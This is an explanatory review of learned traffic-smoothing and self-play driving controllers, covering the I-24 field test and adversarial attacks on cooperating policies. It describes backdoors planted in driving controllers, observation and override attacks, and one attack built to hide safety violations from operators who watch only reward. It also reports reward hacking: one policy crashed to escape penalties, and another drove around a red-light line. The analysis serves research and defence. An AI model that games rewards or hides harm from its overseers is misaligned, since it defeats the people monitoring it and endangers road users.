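The job is harder on a highway. Suppose one car in 25 is automated and the other 24 each have a gain of 1.05. Together those 24 cars enlarge a dip in speed by a factor of 3.2, so the automated car needs a gain of about 0.31 or less to keep waves from growing. It can do this only by leaving room in front. If the car ahead drives 5 m/s below the average speed for 20 seconds, a follower that holds the average speed closes the gap by 100 metres.

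In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and companies, tried this with 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. A human driver steered each car, and the software controlled only its speed. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) explains that the test cars could themselves have caused congestion. The first route considered would have added about 176 left turns an hour at a traffic light that already handled 355. The planners feared that this would overload the light and cause a queue to spill back onto the highway, so they split the cars between two overlapping routes.

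Jang and colleagues trained the main controller with proximal policy optimisation, a standard single-agent method that improves a policy in small steps. In their one-lane simulator, the lead car replayed a human driver's recorded journey on Interstate 24. The automated car followed it, with 24 Intelligent Driver Model cars behind. This setup was fast and needed no detailed model of the highway, but only one car was learning, and it could not affect the traffic ahead.

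The reward took several attempts. The first version penalised the automated car's fuel use and acceleration, and training produced a policy that crashed, because a crash avoided further penalties. A second version gave a constant reward at every step, but the crashes continued. They stopped after the researchers counted the fuel used by all 25 cars and extended the period over which the policy was judged. The policy then kept the largest gap it was allowed, so the next version penalised large gaps. The deployed controller's reward at each step was

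r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃ × (average fuel use of the 25 cars) − c₄ × (1 if the gap is out of bounds, otherwise 0)

where a is now the car's acceleration, v_target is a recommended speed, and c₁ to c₄ are weights.

The recommended speed came from a central speed planner. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the planner combined outside traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent target speeds over the mobile network. Jang and colleagues report that its traffic data were about three minutes old. Stop-and-go waves typically move backwards at around 5 m/s, so a wave could be about 900 metres from its position in the data. At lower speeds, the policy received targets for the car's current position and for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead.

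The deployed policy chose only the speed and following distance set on the car's factory cruise control, and did not receive the distance to the car in front. The cruise control still used its own sensors to avoid collisions. This design allowed the team to use many more cars. The set speed had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second.

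Shared systems caused much of the week's trouble. On Wednesday, the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, it responded slowly or not at all because each request had come to require far too much computation. This was a common-cause failure, but each car still had a driver and its factory cruise control, so a missing target did not leave the car uncontrolled. By Friday the team had fixed the server, and all 100 cars ran the learned policy.

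Jang and colleagues call their algorithms single-agent in their paper's title. The cars did not communicate with one another and treated each other as ordinary traffic. They were linked only through the planner, which used one car's reports when setting targets for others. The same team had used multi-agent reinforcement learning in an earlier simulation of a California freeway, where automating 10% of the cars cut average fuel use by 25%, but it used a different policy on Interstate 24. The field test therefore evaluated many copies of a policy trained alone rather than a jointly trained team.

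### How much fuel the test saved

The saving of about 9% that Jang and colleagues report comes from simulation. With 4% of cars automated, fuel economy rose by 9.1% in a congested scenario based on real Interstate 24 data. Other simulated scenarios gave very different results, shown here for the two versions of the planner that the team combined:

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon without automated cars | With the deployed controller |
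|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0 to 49.2 |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 |

The large gains come from absorbing waves, so they disappear in traffic without waves. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports savings above 15% with the same 4% share because it used recorded journeys with many waves. Any single percentage depends on the traffic the researchers chose.

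Jang and colleagues report trends from the road test but don't give a percentage of fuel saved. Over the week, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 3 million vehicle tracks. Using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday, the researchers grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active test car. Traffic close behind a test car was slower on average, varied less in speed and had lower estimated fuel use. For Friday, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic. The determinant of the covariance matrix, which they used as the measure, was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

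The cars would produce this result if they were absorbing waves, but it could also arise if they were not. Test cars bunch together in slow traffic, so a disproportionate share of the vehicles close behind them come from congested stretches. Vehicles far behind may come from other lanes or quieter parts of the morning. Because the cars' positions were not random, the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of the surrounding traffic.

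The fuel measure has a separate problem, which is that it covers fuel burned per unit of time rather than per distance. The researchers estimated this instantaneous rate from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Slower cars can burn less per second and still use more per kilometre. For example, a hypothetical car that burns 1.00 gram a second at 10 m/s uses 100 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 1.05 grams a second at 11 m/s uses about 95. Because traffic close to the test cars was slower, a lower rate per second does not show that it saved fuel over a journey.

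Comparing days does not solve this. The only day without test cars was Tuesday, when the weather was bad, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves (2024)*, the mean speed on the same highway ranged from 27.3 to 38.5 mph across six weekdays shortly after the test. If that variation is typical, comparing whole days would take roughly 45 days with the controllers on and 45 with them off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3 mph change.

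Researchers could test the controllers more efficiently by switching them on and off at random within each morning, provided that they left enough time for old waves to clear and compared fuel per mile for all traffic. A longer baseline is at least available now, since *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing (2026)* uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same cameras in 2024.

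The test did show that a policy trained in a simple simulator can run on 100 cars in dense traffic. The policy's effect on fuel use is plausible but unproven. In their review, Korbmacher and colleagues say the controller improved traffic flow and reduced waves. They state this more firmly than Jang and colleagues, who call the results of the original analysis preliminary.

### False data and hidden triggers

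A controller that can absorb waves can also create them. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Stop-and-Go* with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a neural network. The controller drives normally until it senses a particular pattern, then takes the action the attacker chose. They designed the patterns using traffic physics and tested two attacks on simulated one-lane and two-lane loops. In one, the car slowed down and sped up to set off stop-and-go waves. In the other, which they call an insurance attack, it accelerated into the car in front.

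These results come from a simulator, and the attacker must be able to tamper with the controller before it is installed. In the design used on Interstate 24, factory cruise control should prevent a learned policy from driving into the car ahead, because the cruise control sets the final acceleration and measures the gap itself. It would not prevent an attack that creates a traffic wave, because the limits on the speed setting allow 15 mph below the car's recent average, and that average falls as the car slows. Repeated commands could therefore slow a car from 50 mph to 20 mph without breaking a limit.

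The gain determines how far such a slowdown would spread. If a compromised car slowed by 2 m/s among followers with a gain of 0.95, the dip would fall below 1 m/s by the 14th follower. At the average gain of 1.23 in the test by Gunter and colleagues, it would exceed 8 m/s by the seventh. String stability limits the damage from a false reading or a planted trigger, even if nobody detects the attack.

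Connected cars have a different weakness, because the messages that make them stable also allow them to drive closer together. Korbmacher and colleagues cite tests in which communication reduced the time gap from 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds, which is 18 metres at 30 m/s. If a false message hides the leader's hard braking, and the follower, relying on its own sensors, brakes equally hard but one second later, it travels an extra 30 metres before braking and hits the leader. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, it would stop in time.

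False data could also enter through a central planner. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers (2023)* describes the Interstate 24 design, in which each car uploads its observations to a shared database and the planner uses them to calculate speeds for the fleet. A false report of a jam could therefore slow many cars at once. String stability would not prevent this common-cause failure. Before acting on a car's report, the planner would need to check it against other sources, such as reports from neighbouring cars or the outside traffic data it already receives.

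## Attacks on cooperating policies

When robots learn together, a false reading given to one of them can make its partners fail too. Suppose the two cars at the narrow gap settled on "northbound first", and an attacker makes the northbound car perceive an obstacle in the gap. The northbound car waits, and the southbound car also waits, as it learned to do, although its own sensors and software work perfectly. If the cars had settled on "southbound first", a false reading that sent the northbound car forward would cause a collision.

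### What an attacker can reach

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can change. In an observation attack, the attacker slightly alters a machine's sensor readings, changing each by at most ε. The attack leaves the policy itself unchanged, and the policy responds to the false readings as it would to true ones.

Attackers differ mainly in what they know. White-box attackers have access to the policy networks, while black-box attackers do not. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) point out in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that black-box attackers in earlier work still had to build a stand-in for the policy, either by training one in the original simulator or by copying recorded behaviour. They study two weaker attackers. One can read and alter the agents' observations, for example by intercepting messages on a network. The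 other alters observations without seeing them, for example by sending false GPS signals to a receiver. The paper does not address how either attacker would gain the ability to alter observations.

An attacker with deeper access can override a machine's actions by changing the commands its policy sends to the motors. An attacker who controls a whole team member can do even more, because they can make it do anything it is physically capable of. The other members then sense its behavior accurately, and the harm comes from how they respond.

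A hostile road user outside the cooperating group can attack just by driving nearby, without access to anyone's electronics. It is harder to know which manoeuvre will make a particular policy fail. In research, the hostile driver learns this by practising against the victim in a simulator, so a real attacker would need a copy of the policy or a good imitation.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before deployment, corrupting the rewards, the simulated environment, or the observations and actions from which the agents learn. The backdoor that set off stop-and-go waves was planted this way, and Zhu and colleagues describe later attacks in which a corrupted agent's influence passes through uncorrupted teammates. Poisoning requires access to the developer's training process, which is hard to get, but if an operator installs the same poisoned policy in every car, the whole fleet will carry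 the backdoor.

### Harm that passes through teammates

An adversarial policy is trained to make other policies fail through its behaviour alone. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a team with one malicious member. The method steers the other members away from their normal choices and towards a specific kind of bad cooperation. It worked in the combat game StarCraft II, in simulated robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents, and on a real robot swarm.

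This comes close to the narrow definition of a cascade. The healthy agents receive true observations and run unaltered policies, and they would have cooperated well if the malicious agent had behaved normally. However, their failures may not cause further failures, since one malicious agent can mislead all the others directly.

Teammates can also limit the damage, for example by covering for a robot that has gone wrong. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on this ability. The attack overrides the action of one randomly chosen agent, then for the next three steps overrides the actions of the agents most likely to change their plans in response. In StarCraft II, these are often units that would have moved to heal or shield the first victim. A learned model of the game picks a moment when the attack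 should do the most damage.

Across six StarCraft scenarios, an ordinary team won an average of 98.7% of its battles without interference. Its average fell to 78.6% under random overrides, 69.6% under an earlier attack that picks victims one at a time, and 39.4% under Wolfpack. The Wolfpack results ranged from 10.4% to 84.4% across scenarios. In the two scenarios where Lee and colleagues tested it, attacking the units nearest to the first victim did less damage than attacking the units expected to help it, which suggests that the helpers' actions matter, not just their positions.

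Wolfpack's results are weaker evidence of cascading failure than they appear, because the attacker overrides each helper directly. The attacker uses the first agent's failure to choose its next targets, but that failure doesn't cause the helpers to fail. The experiment does show how much a team's good record can depend on a few members' ability to rescue the rest. That dependence would also matter if those members broke down by accident.

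Lee and colleagues then used adversarial training, the most common defence in this field, in which a policy practises against an attacker until it learns to cope. They trained a team while Wolfpack attacked it. The new team won 93.4% of its battles under Wolfpack and 99.4% without interference. In one replayed battle, units that the attacker had left alone had learned to protect those it had overridden. The team also did better than its rivals against the two other attacks, so what it had learned was not limited to countering Wolfpack.

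Andam and colleagues attack the agents' agreement about what is in front of them. Two robots trying to intercept a moving object may miss it if small errors make them perceive it in different places. Observations of the same scene are normally similar enough for a neural network to predict one agent's view from the others'. The attacker looks for small changes to the observations that make this prediction as bad as possible. A blind attacker, which can't check whether the agents agree, instead shifts each agent's readings in a direction unrelated to its partners' shifts.

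Both attacks were tested on 22 simulated tasks. In six of the ten tasks where agents gather food on a grid, at least one of the two matched or beat an attack that had learned to imitate the policy. The attack that could read observations worked with recordings from as few as 1,000 steps and remained strong when it altered only half the agents. In five of six tasks where four robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, the new attacks did nearly as much damage as the imitation attack.

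Much of this damage is delay. The time needed to gather the food increased by at most about 285%, at a limit of 0.75, which permits very large changes. At a limit of 0.1, the change ranged from 6% less time to 34% more. Andam and colleagues argue that delay is a more plausible outcome than total failure when an attacker has so little access. In a real warehouse, delays would cost money but would not necessarily endanger anyone.

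### More safety violations at the same reward

Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained under a limit on safety cost and measured how far the attack raised that cost. Their attacker also tries to keep the team's reward from falling, so that an operator who watches only task performance would see nothing wrong.

The attacker evaluates the compromised agents' actions together. At the narrow gap, either car can go safely alone, but they crash if both go, and an attacker who evaluated each car's action separately would miss this. The attacker also accounts for how the healthy agents will respond. If a team is operating right at its safety limit and some members push the cost up, the others' best response includes an action that brings it back down. Zhu and colleagues call this cooperative resistance and prove that it exists for small deviations, provided that the healthy agents' actions can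 affect the cost and that these agents respond optimally. The attacker therefore looks for actions that remain dangerous after the strongest resistance it expects, and alters observations so that the compromised agents choose actions close to those.

In the main experiment, six agents controlled parts of two simulated robot hands that had to turn two objects. The safety cost counted the time steps in which one finger moved beyond its permitted range. The attacker had full access to the policies, the critics used in training and the state of the whole scene. The table shows the results with three randomly chosen agents compromised and a limit of 0.06. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO are methods that build a safety limit into training.

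| Training method and condition | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, undisturbed | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, attack | 626.6 | 21.4 |
| MACPO, undisturbed | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| MACPO, random noise | 497.4 | 128.8 |
| MACPO, attack | 537.6 | 129.8 |

Under attack, the MAPPO-Lagrangian team went from no violations to about 21 per episode, and its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. That rise is small compared with the spread of about 37 points between runs, so the safest conclusion is that reward did not fall. A safety limit rules out some actions that would earn reward, so an attack that makes the team take them can raise both reward and violations.

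Random noise did not affect the safety of the MAPPO-Lagrangian team, so an engineer who tested it only with noisy sensors would have passed it. For the MACPO team, noise harmed safety almost exactly as much as the deliberate attack did, so that team would be unsafe with ordinary sensor errors of the same size, even without an attacker. The noise did lower the MACPO team's reward, which would have given an operator a better chance of noticing.

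The new attack, which anticipates how teammates will respond, is only a little stronger than an older one that was designed for a single learner and simply maximises predicted cost. Against MAPPO-Lagrangian with three compromised agents, the older attack reached 18.6, and the new one was 2.8 higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 5.57).

It is also unclear how much of the harm passed from one agent to another. Whether a violation occurs depends on a single finger. If one agent moves that finger, a random choice of three of the six agents includes that agent half the time, and the attacker can then cause violations without involving any other agent. The agents are also parts of two connected hands, which makes them a poor model of separate vehicles on a road.

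Zhu and colleagues ran one test with traffic, in which six simulated cars, one of them compromised, crossed an intersection without signals. They calculated a danger score from how soon nearby cars would collide if they kept their current speeds, so a higher score means closer calls but not necessarily crashes. The new method of choosing the compromised car's actions raised this score more than the older attacks did. The healthy cars' actions also varied more from step to step when the score was high, which is consistent with their compensating for the compromised car.

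### A bound that grows with the square

Zhu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much an attack can raise the expected safety cost when the attacker alters observations for a single step:

increase in cost ≤ 2m²εL × c_ind × (p_unsafe + γ/(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the limit on each change. L measures how sharply the most sensitive policy reacts to a change in its input, and c_ind measures how much any one agent can affect the cost. p_unsafe is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, whatever the agents do, and γ is the discount factor.

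The formula contains m² because it multiplies two worst cases that each grow in proportion to m. Altering one agent's observations by up to ε can shift the probabilities of its actions by at most εL, so altering the observations of m agents can shift the team's probabilities by at most mεL. Changing one agent's action can change the expected cost by at most B, so changing m actions can change it by at most mB. Multiplying the two gives m²εLB, and the factor of 2 comes from how the shift in probabilities is defined. The rest of the formula is the value Zhu and colleagues assume for B.

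The cost would reach this upper bound only if every compromised policy reacted as sharply as the most sensitive one and every changed action did the greatest possible harm in the same direction. An actual attack could raise the cost by much less, or not at all.

The measured increases in cost grew much more slowly than the square of the number of compromised agents. Under MACPO, the cost rose by 40.4 with one compromised agent, 60.3 with two and 63.7 with three, whereas quadratic growth would have given about 364 with three. Under MAPPO-Lagrangian, the increases were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4, and quadratic growth would have given about 75 with three. Under a third method, WCMASAC, the increases were 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1, which is close to linear.

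The bound is also too loose to certify much. Zhu and colleagues give a larger bound for an attack that lasts a whole episode. With one compromised agent, ε at 0.06 and γ at 0.99, it allows the total discounted cost to rise by at least 1,188 × L × c_ind. If each step costs at most 1, that total can never exceed 100, so the bound is higher than any possible increase unless L × c_ind is below about 0.08. The bound also rises steadily with ε, whereas in the experiments larger changes did not always raise the cost.

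One part of the theory does match the results. Zhu and colleagues infer from the bound that compromising more agents may do more harm than altering the same agents' readings more strongly. In their tests with a simulated running robot, compromising more agents generally had a clearer effect than raising ε. For a team of robots, this suggests that preventing one break-in from compromising every robot may matter more than detecting slightly smaller changes in each robot's readings.

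### Training one driver against an attacker

Adversarial training for road vehicles has mostly involved a single learning car. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The other vehicles follow fixed rules. The learning car receives its own speed and heading, along with the positions and speeds of six neighbours, and controls only its acceleration.

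Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, trains the driver and an attacker together. Earlier attackers often tried to lower the driver's total reward, which they could do by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. IGCARL rewards its attacker only for collisions and lets it plan over many steps, so that small errors can add up before the car reaches the junction. During training, the driver's actions on true observations must carry a low risk of collision, and its actions on altered observations must stay close to those it would have taken on the true ones.

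In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, present a later method called CARRL, which lets the attacker alter the observations in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. They chose a limit because they see danger in driving as concentrated in a few moments. The limit makes attacked steps rare in the training data, so CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each of the driver's training batches from them.

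The table gives the percentage of left turns that ended in a collision. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, the method used for the Interstate 24 controller, and here it has no defence against attacks. DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training.

| Test and driver | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, PPO | 0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 | – |
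| Fan and colleagues, DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 | – |
| Fan and colleagues, IGCARL | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 | – |
| Wei and colleagues, PPO | 0 | – | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Wei and colleagues, DARRL | 18.3 | – | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, CARRL | 0 | – | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 |

The undefended driver never crashed in undisturbed tests but crashed almost every time under attack, so a perfect record in normal traffic is very weak evidence of how it will respond to false readings.

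Both new methods help a lot, though less than their abstracts might suggest. Fan and colleagues report a relative improvement in success rate of at least 27.9% over the previous best. At the largest perturbation, the rate rose from 68.2% to 87.2%, or 19 percentage points. At the smallest perturbation, IGCARL crashed in 4% of turns, while SAC, a standard method with no special defence, crashed in 0.6%. CARRL's protection is also limited, since its collision rate jumps from 4.4% to 38.7% when ε goes from 0.05 to 0.07. When nobody is attacking, it drives about 15% more slowly than PPO.

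The two papers tested CARRL and IGCARL under different conditions, so the table does not show that CARRL is safer. DARRL, an earlier method that appears in both papers, crashed in 1.5% of undisturbed turns in one and 18.3% in the other. One paper's attacker can also interfere at every step, while the other's can interfere at no more than five.

IGCARL's collision rate was 25.5% when the attacker's limit was 0.03 but only 12.8% when it was 0.05. This is odd because the larger limit allows every change the smaller one does, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with it. If the same trained driver faced both, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed attacks that were available to it. If Fan and colleagues retrained the driver for each limit, the difference may come from the training. In either case, a collision rate under attack reflects only the attacks that one attacker found, and a better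 attacker might find more.

The values of ε also have to be converted into physical distances to judge how large they are. CARRL's driver takes account of vehicles up to 200 metres away. If the software scaled those distances to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 would move another car by 10 metres. A change that is small as a network input could be large on a street, where a second sensor might well contradict it.

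### Hostile traffic

An attacker outside the car can influence it only through what the car accurately observes. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained such an attacker on a simulated highway in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a driver among vehicles that follow fixed rules, then trained a hostile vehicle against that driver. The reward for the hostile vehicle was 1 if only the driver crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the hostile vehicle crashed. Finally, they trained a new driver among the hostile vehicles.

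The original driver earned less reward in hostile traffic. Over 100 test runs in that traffic, the retrained driver earned more on average and lasted longer. Srinivasan and colleagues give neither collision nor success rates, and reward is a poor substitute because a crash subtracts only 1 point while each step of fast driving adds 0.5, so two extra fast steps offset a crash. The result supports the idea that a driver can learn to cope with aggression it encountered in training, but it does not show how many crashes the retraining prevented.

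The hostile vehicles learned individually, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave coordinated attacks by several vehicles to future work. Such attacks could be much harder to escape. A car cut off by one aggressive driver can usually change lanes or slow down, but two vehicles working together could prevent it from doing either.

Adversarial training can also make a driving policy too cautious. A policy trained mostly against attackers may treat ordinary people as attackers, braking for harmless movements or never entering a busy junction. CARRL's separate store of attacked steps and IGCARL's restrictions are meant to prevent this overreaction, but CARRL's lower speed suggests that they do not remove it entirely.

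### How realistic these attackers are

Some researchers doubt that the attacks studied in this field are practical. Andam and colleagues call it impractical to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge of a deployed policy. Wei and colleagues consider continuous interference unrealistic. Fan and colleagues write that physical attacks, such as printed patterns that confuse a camera, are expensive and sensitive to conditions, and often fail to work in new situations.

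Speed is another obstacle. Zhu and colleagues' attack took about 0.6 seconds to compute for each step of the simulation, which pauses during the computation. Real traffic keeps moving, and the self-play cars at Applied Intuition choose a movement every 0.2 seconds. Better hardware or an attack prepared in advance could reduce the delay.

The simulated left-turning cars also lack the protection of a factory cruise control, which many real cars have. Their policy sets the acceleration directly. An attacker on Interstate 24 would have had to deceive the cruise control as well as the policy.

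The best reply to these doubts is that a developer can use the same attacks as an audit. Zhu and colleagues defend the assumption of full access as a way to expose weaknesses that milder tests miss. Their results support this, since the deliberate attack worsened the MAPPO-Lagrangian team's safety record while random noise left it unchanged. Full access is also realistic for an audit, because a developer has its own networks and simulator, and as much computing time as it is willing to pay for.

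An attack that causes a collision in simulation proves that the policy responds dangerously to some input within the attack's limit. Engineers can then ask whether a dirty lens, a faulty radar or a hacker could produce that input. But they cannot use the collision rate under attack, even one of 99%, to predict how often a car will crash when nobody is attacking it. A low rate does not guarantee safety either, because the search may have missed a worse attack. These rates are most useful for comparing two versions of the same policy under the same attack.

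There is little evidence from physical machines. Li and colleagues' attack on a robot swarm is the clearest case of harm passing through real cooperating robots, and they describe it as the first success of its kind. It also requires the least access to the victims, since a malicious robot only has to behave badly where the others respond to it. Protecting the healthy robots' sensors and software would not stop such an attack. The driving results come from simulators and concern one car at a time.

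A common-cause failure may be the more immediate worry for commercial fleets. Andam and colleagues note that a change that fools one policy often fools others trained for the same task, even when their networks differ. If a fleet's cars all run the same software, an attacker who found a reliable way to make one robotaxi stop, such as a sign or a pattern on the road, could use it on every car that passed.

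## Policies that meet conditions they were not trained for

A driving policy can fail without any attacker if conditions differ enough from those it was trained in. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. The place and its traffic rules may be new, the vehicle may respond differently to steering and braking, or other road users may behave in unfamiliar ways.

Any learned driving policy can perform poorly in a new city or a heavier vehicle. Policies that learned together have particular trouble with unfamiliar partners, because much of what each one learned is how the others behave. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that copies of one policy have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road. The copies may also drive much closer together than human reaction times would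 allow, since every car around them responds as they would.

### What a change of partners costs

Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured this in a simulator built on traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. They trained a policy by self-play on 200 nine-second scenes, then tested it in two ways. In one test, copies of the policy drove every car. In the other, one copy drove among cars that replayed recorded human driving. The table shows the percentage of tested cars that collided. The second policy in the table was trained with a small penalty for departing from human driving habits.

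| Policy | Scenes | Among copies | Among recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Training | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Plain self-play | New | 8.9 | 27.3 |
| Human-regularised | Training | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| Human-regularised | New | 6.4 | 14.7 |

For plain self-play, moving to new scenes with copies of the policy still as partners added about 5 percentage points, while changing the partners in the original scenes added 20. The new scenes came from the same set of recordings, so moving to another country might have added more.

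Some of the collisions with recorded drivers were unavoidable, because recorded cars do not react. But the human-regularised policy collided less than half as often on the same recordings, so at least 14 of the 24 percentage points were avoidable.

Human regularisation adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = (1 − λ) × (ordinary PPO loss) + λ × Σ τ(a | o) log[ τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ]

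Here π is the policy in training and τ is a reference policy that imitates 30 minutes of human driving. The sum over all possible actions is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and grows when π gives little probability to actions that people often take. With λ at 0.06, the cars' average distance from the human drivers' recorded paths fell by about 60%, while the share of cars that reached their goal fell by about one percentage point.

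The reference policy drove poorly, colliding in 12% to 14% of cases. It only had to supply driving habits, because the self-play cars learned to avoid crashes by trial and error.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tried a wider range of partners. In each of 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, they surrounded one driver under test with different kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if that driver causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it earns marks for comfort and for keeping to its lane.

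| Driver under test | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 20.6 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| PDM, a stronger rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| SMART, which imitates people | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| PDM with the self-play policy as backup | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. Their scores only partly support this, because the Intelligent Driver Model, which was not trained, lost 41% of its score when recorded people replaced self-play traffic, while the self-play policy lost 38%. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for almost any driver. The exception is SMART, which learned from human recordings and did best with recorded people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's experiment is better evidence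 of partner shift, because it compares two self-play policies in the same traffic.

In the same benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues could make the self-play traffic more aggressive or more cautious, and every driver they tested scored lower in the cautious traffic. They do not explain why, but hesitant cars may hold up the cars behind them. If so, a fleet of very cautious vehicles could make the roads harder for everyone else.

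### Gigaflow and the three million kilometres

One way to prevent narrow conventions is to make the copies behave differently from one another. Gigaflow, developed at Apple, does this across 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, all controlled by a single network of six million parameters. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) gave every road user its own randomly chosen reward weights, for example for avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights and driving smoothly. As a result, some drivers are careful, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic.

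Each road user can observe only its own weights, so it cannot tell whether an approaching car is careful or reckless and has to learn to cope with both.

The finished policy outscored specialised drivers on three standard benchmarks without having trained on any of them. On Waymax, which starts from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it collided in 187 of 44,097 runs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. In the others, either another car made a move that the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into its car, or the run began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

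In the tests on Waymax and nuPlan, another benchmark based on recorded scenes, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. The scenes were real, but these cars mostly followed simple rules, so the abstract's description of the tests as taking place among human drivers is somewhat overstated.

Gigaflow's best-known figure comes from a separate test, in which cars travelled an average of more than 3 million simulated kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with American drivers, who have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. But every other road user in the test ran the same policy, with its reward weights set to put safety first. The researchers also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement and let the cars choose actions more often than in training.

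Either pair of cars at the narrow gap would have had a perfect record in a test like this. The 3 million km figure measures how well copies of the policy cooperate. That would be useful for a closed site where one operator controls every vehicle, but it does not predict how often the policy would crash among people.

### The Tartu replication

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried the same approach with open-source software. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports much weaker results. CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 is a benchmark that scores a car on how much of a route it completes and the rules it breaks. The team's Transformer, the best-known type of network it used, scored 29 on the benchmark's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

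The Transformer lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules rather than by crashing, and it also failed to finish some routes. Across three CARLA benchmarks it collided with 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, which is broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The Tartu simulator penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction. The team attributes these violations to that mismatch, which makes them weak evidence of whether the car would endanger anyone.

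The remaining 16% are cases of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and cross the junction without a penalty. The team suggests closing this loophole with an extra penalty for being in the junction on red, but others may remain unnoticed.

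The team did not penalize the car for driving over stop lines, because most stop lines in Tartu belong to yield signs and the map does not distinguish these from the lines at stop signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations on CARLA, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or beyond the sign. The other 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous.

Policies also became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In some, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle in front while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to end the standoff. The learned policy was facing a car that followed CARLA's fixed script, much like the mixed pair at the narrow gap in which both cars wait. In other cases, the car stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had enough room to finish. The team suspects that these turns were too different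 from the ones in training.

If a fleet ran this policy, every car would be prone to stop in the same turns. That would be a common-cause failure, and each stopped car could start a cascade by blocking the cars behind it.

Early versions of the policy also steered too much or too little to make any meaningful progress in CARLA, because it models steering and acceleration in more detail than the training simulator. The team solved this by varying the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. A car could not observe its own setting, so it had to correct itself as it drove.

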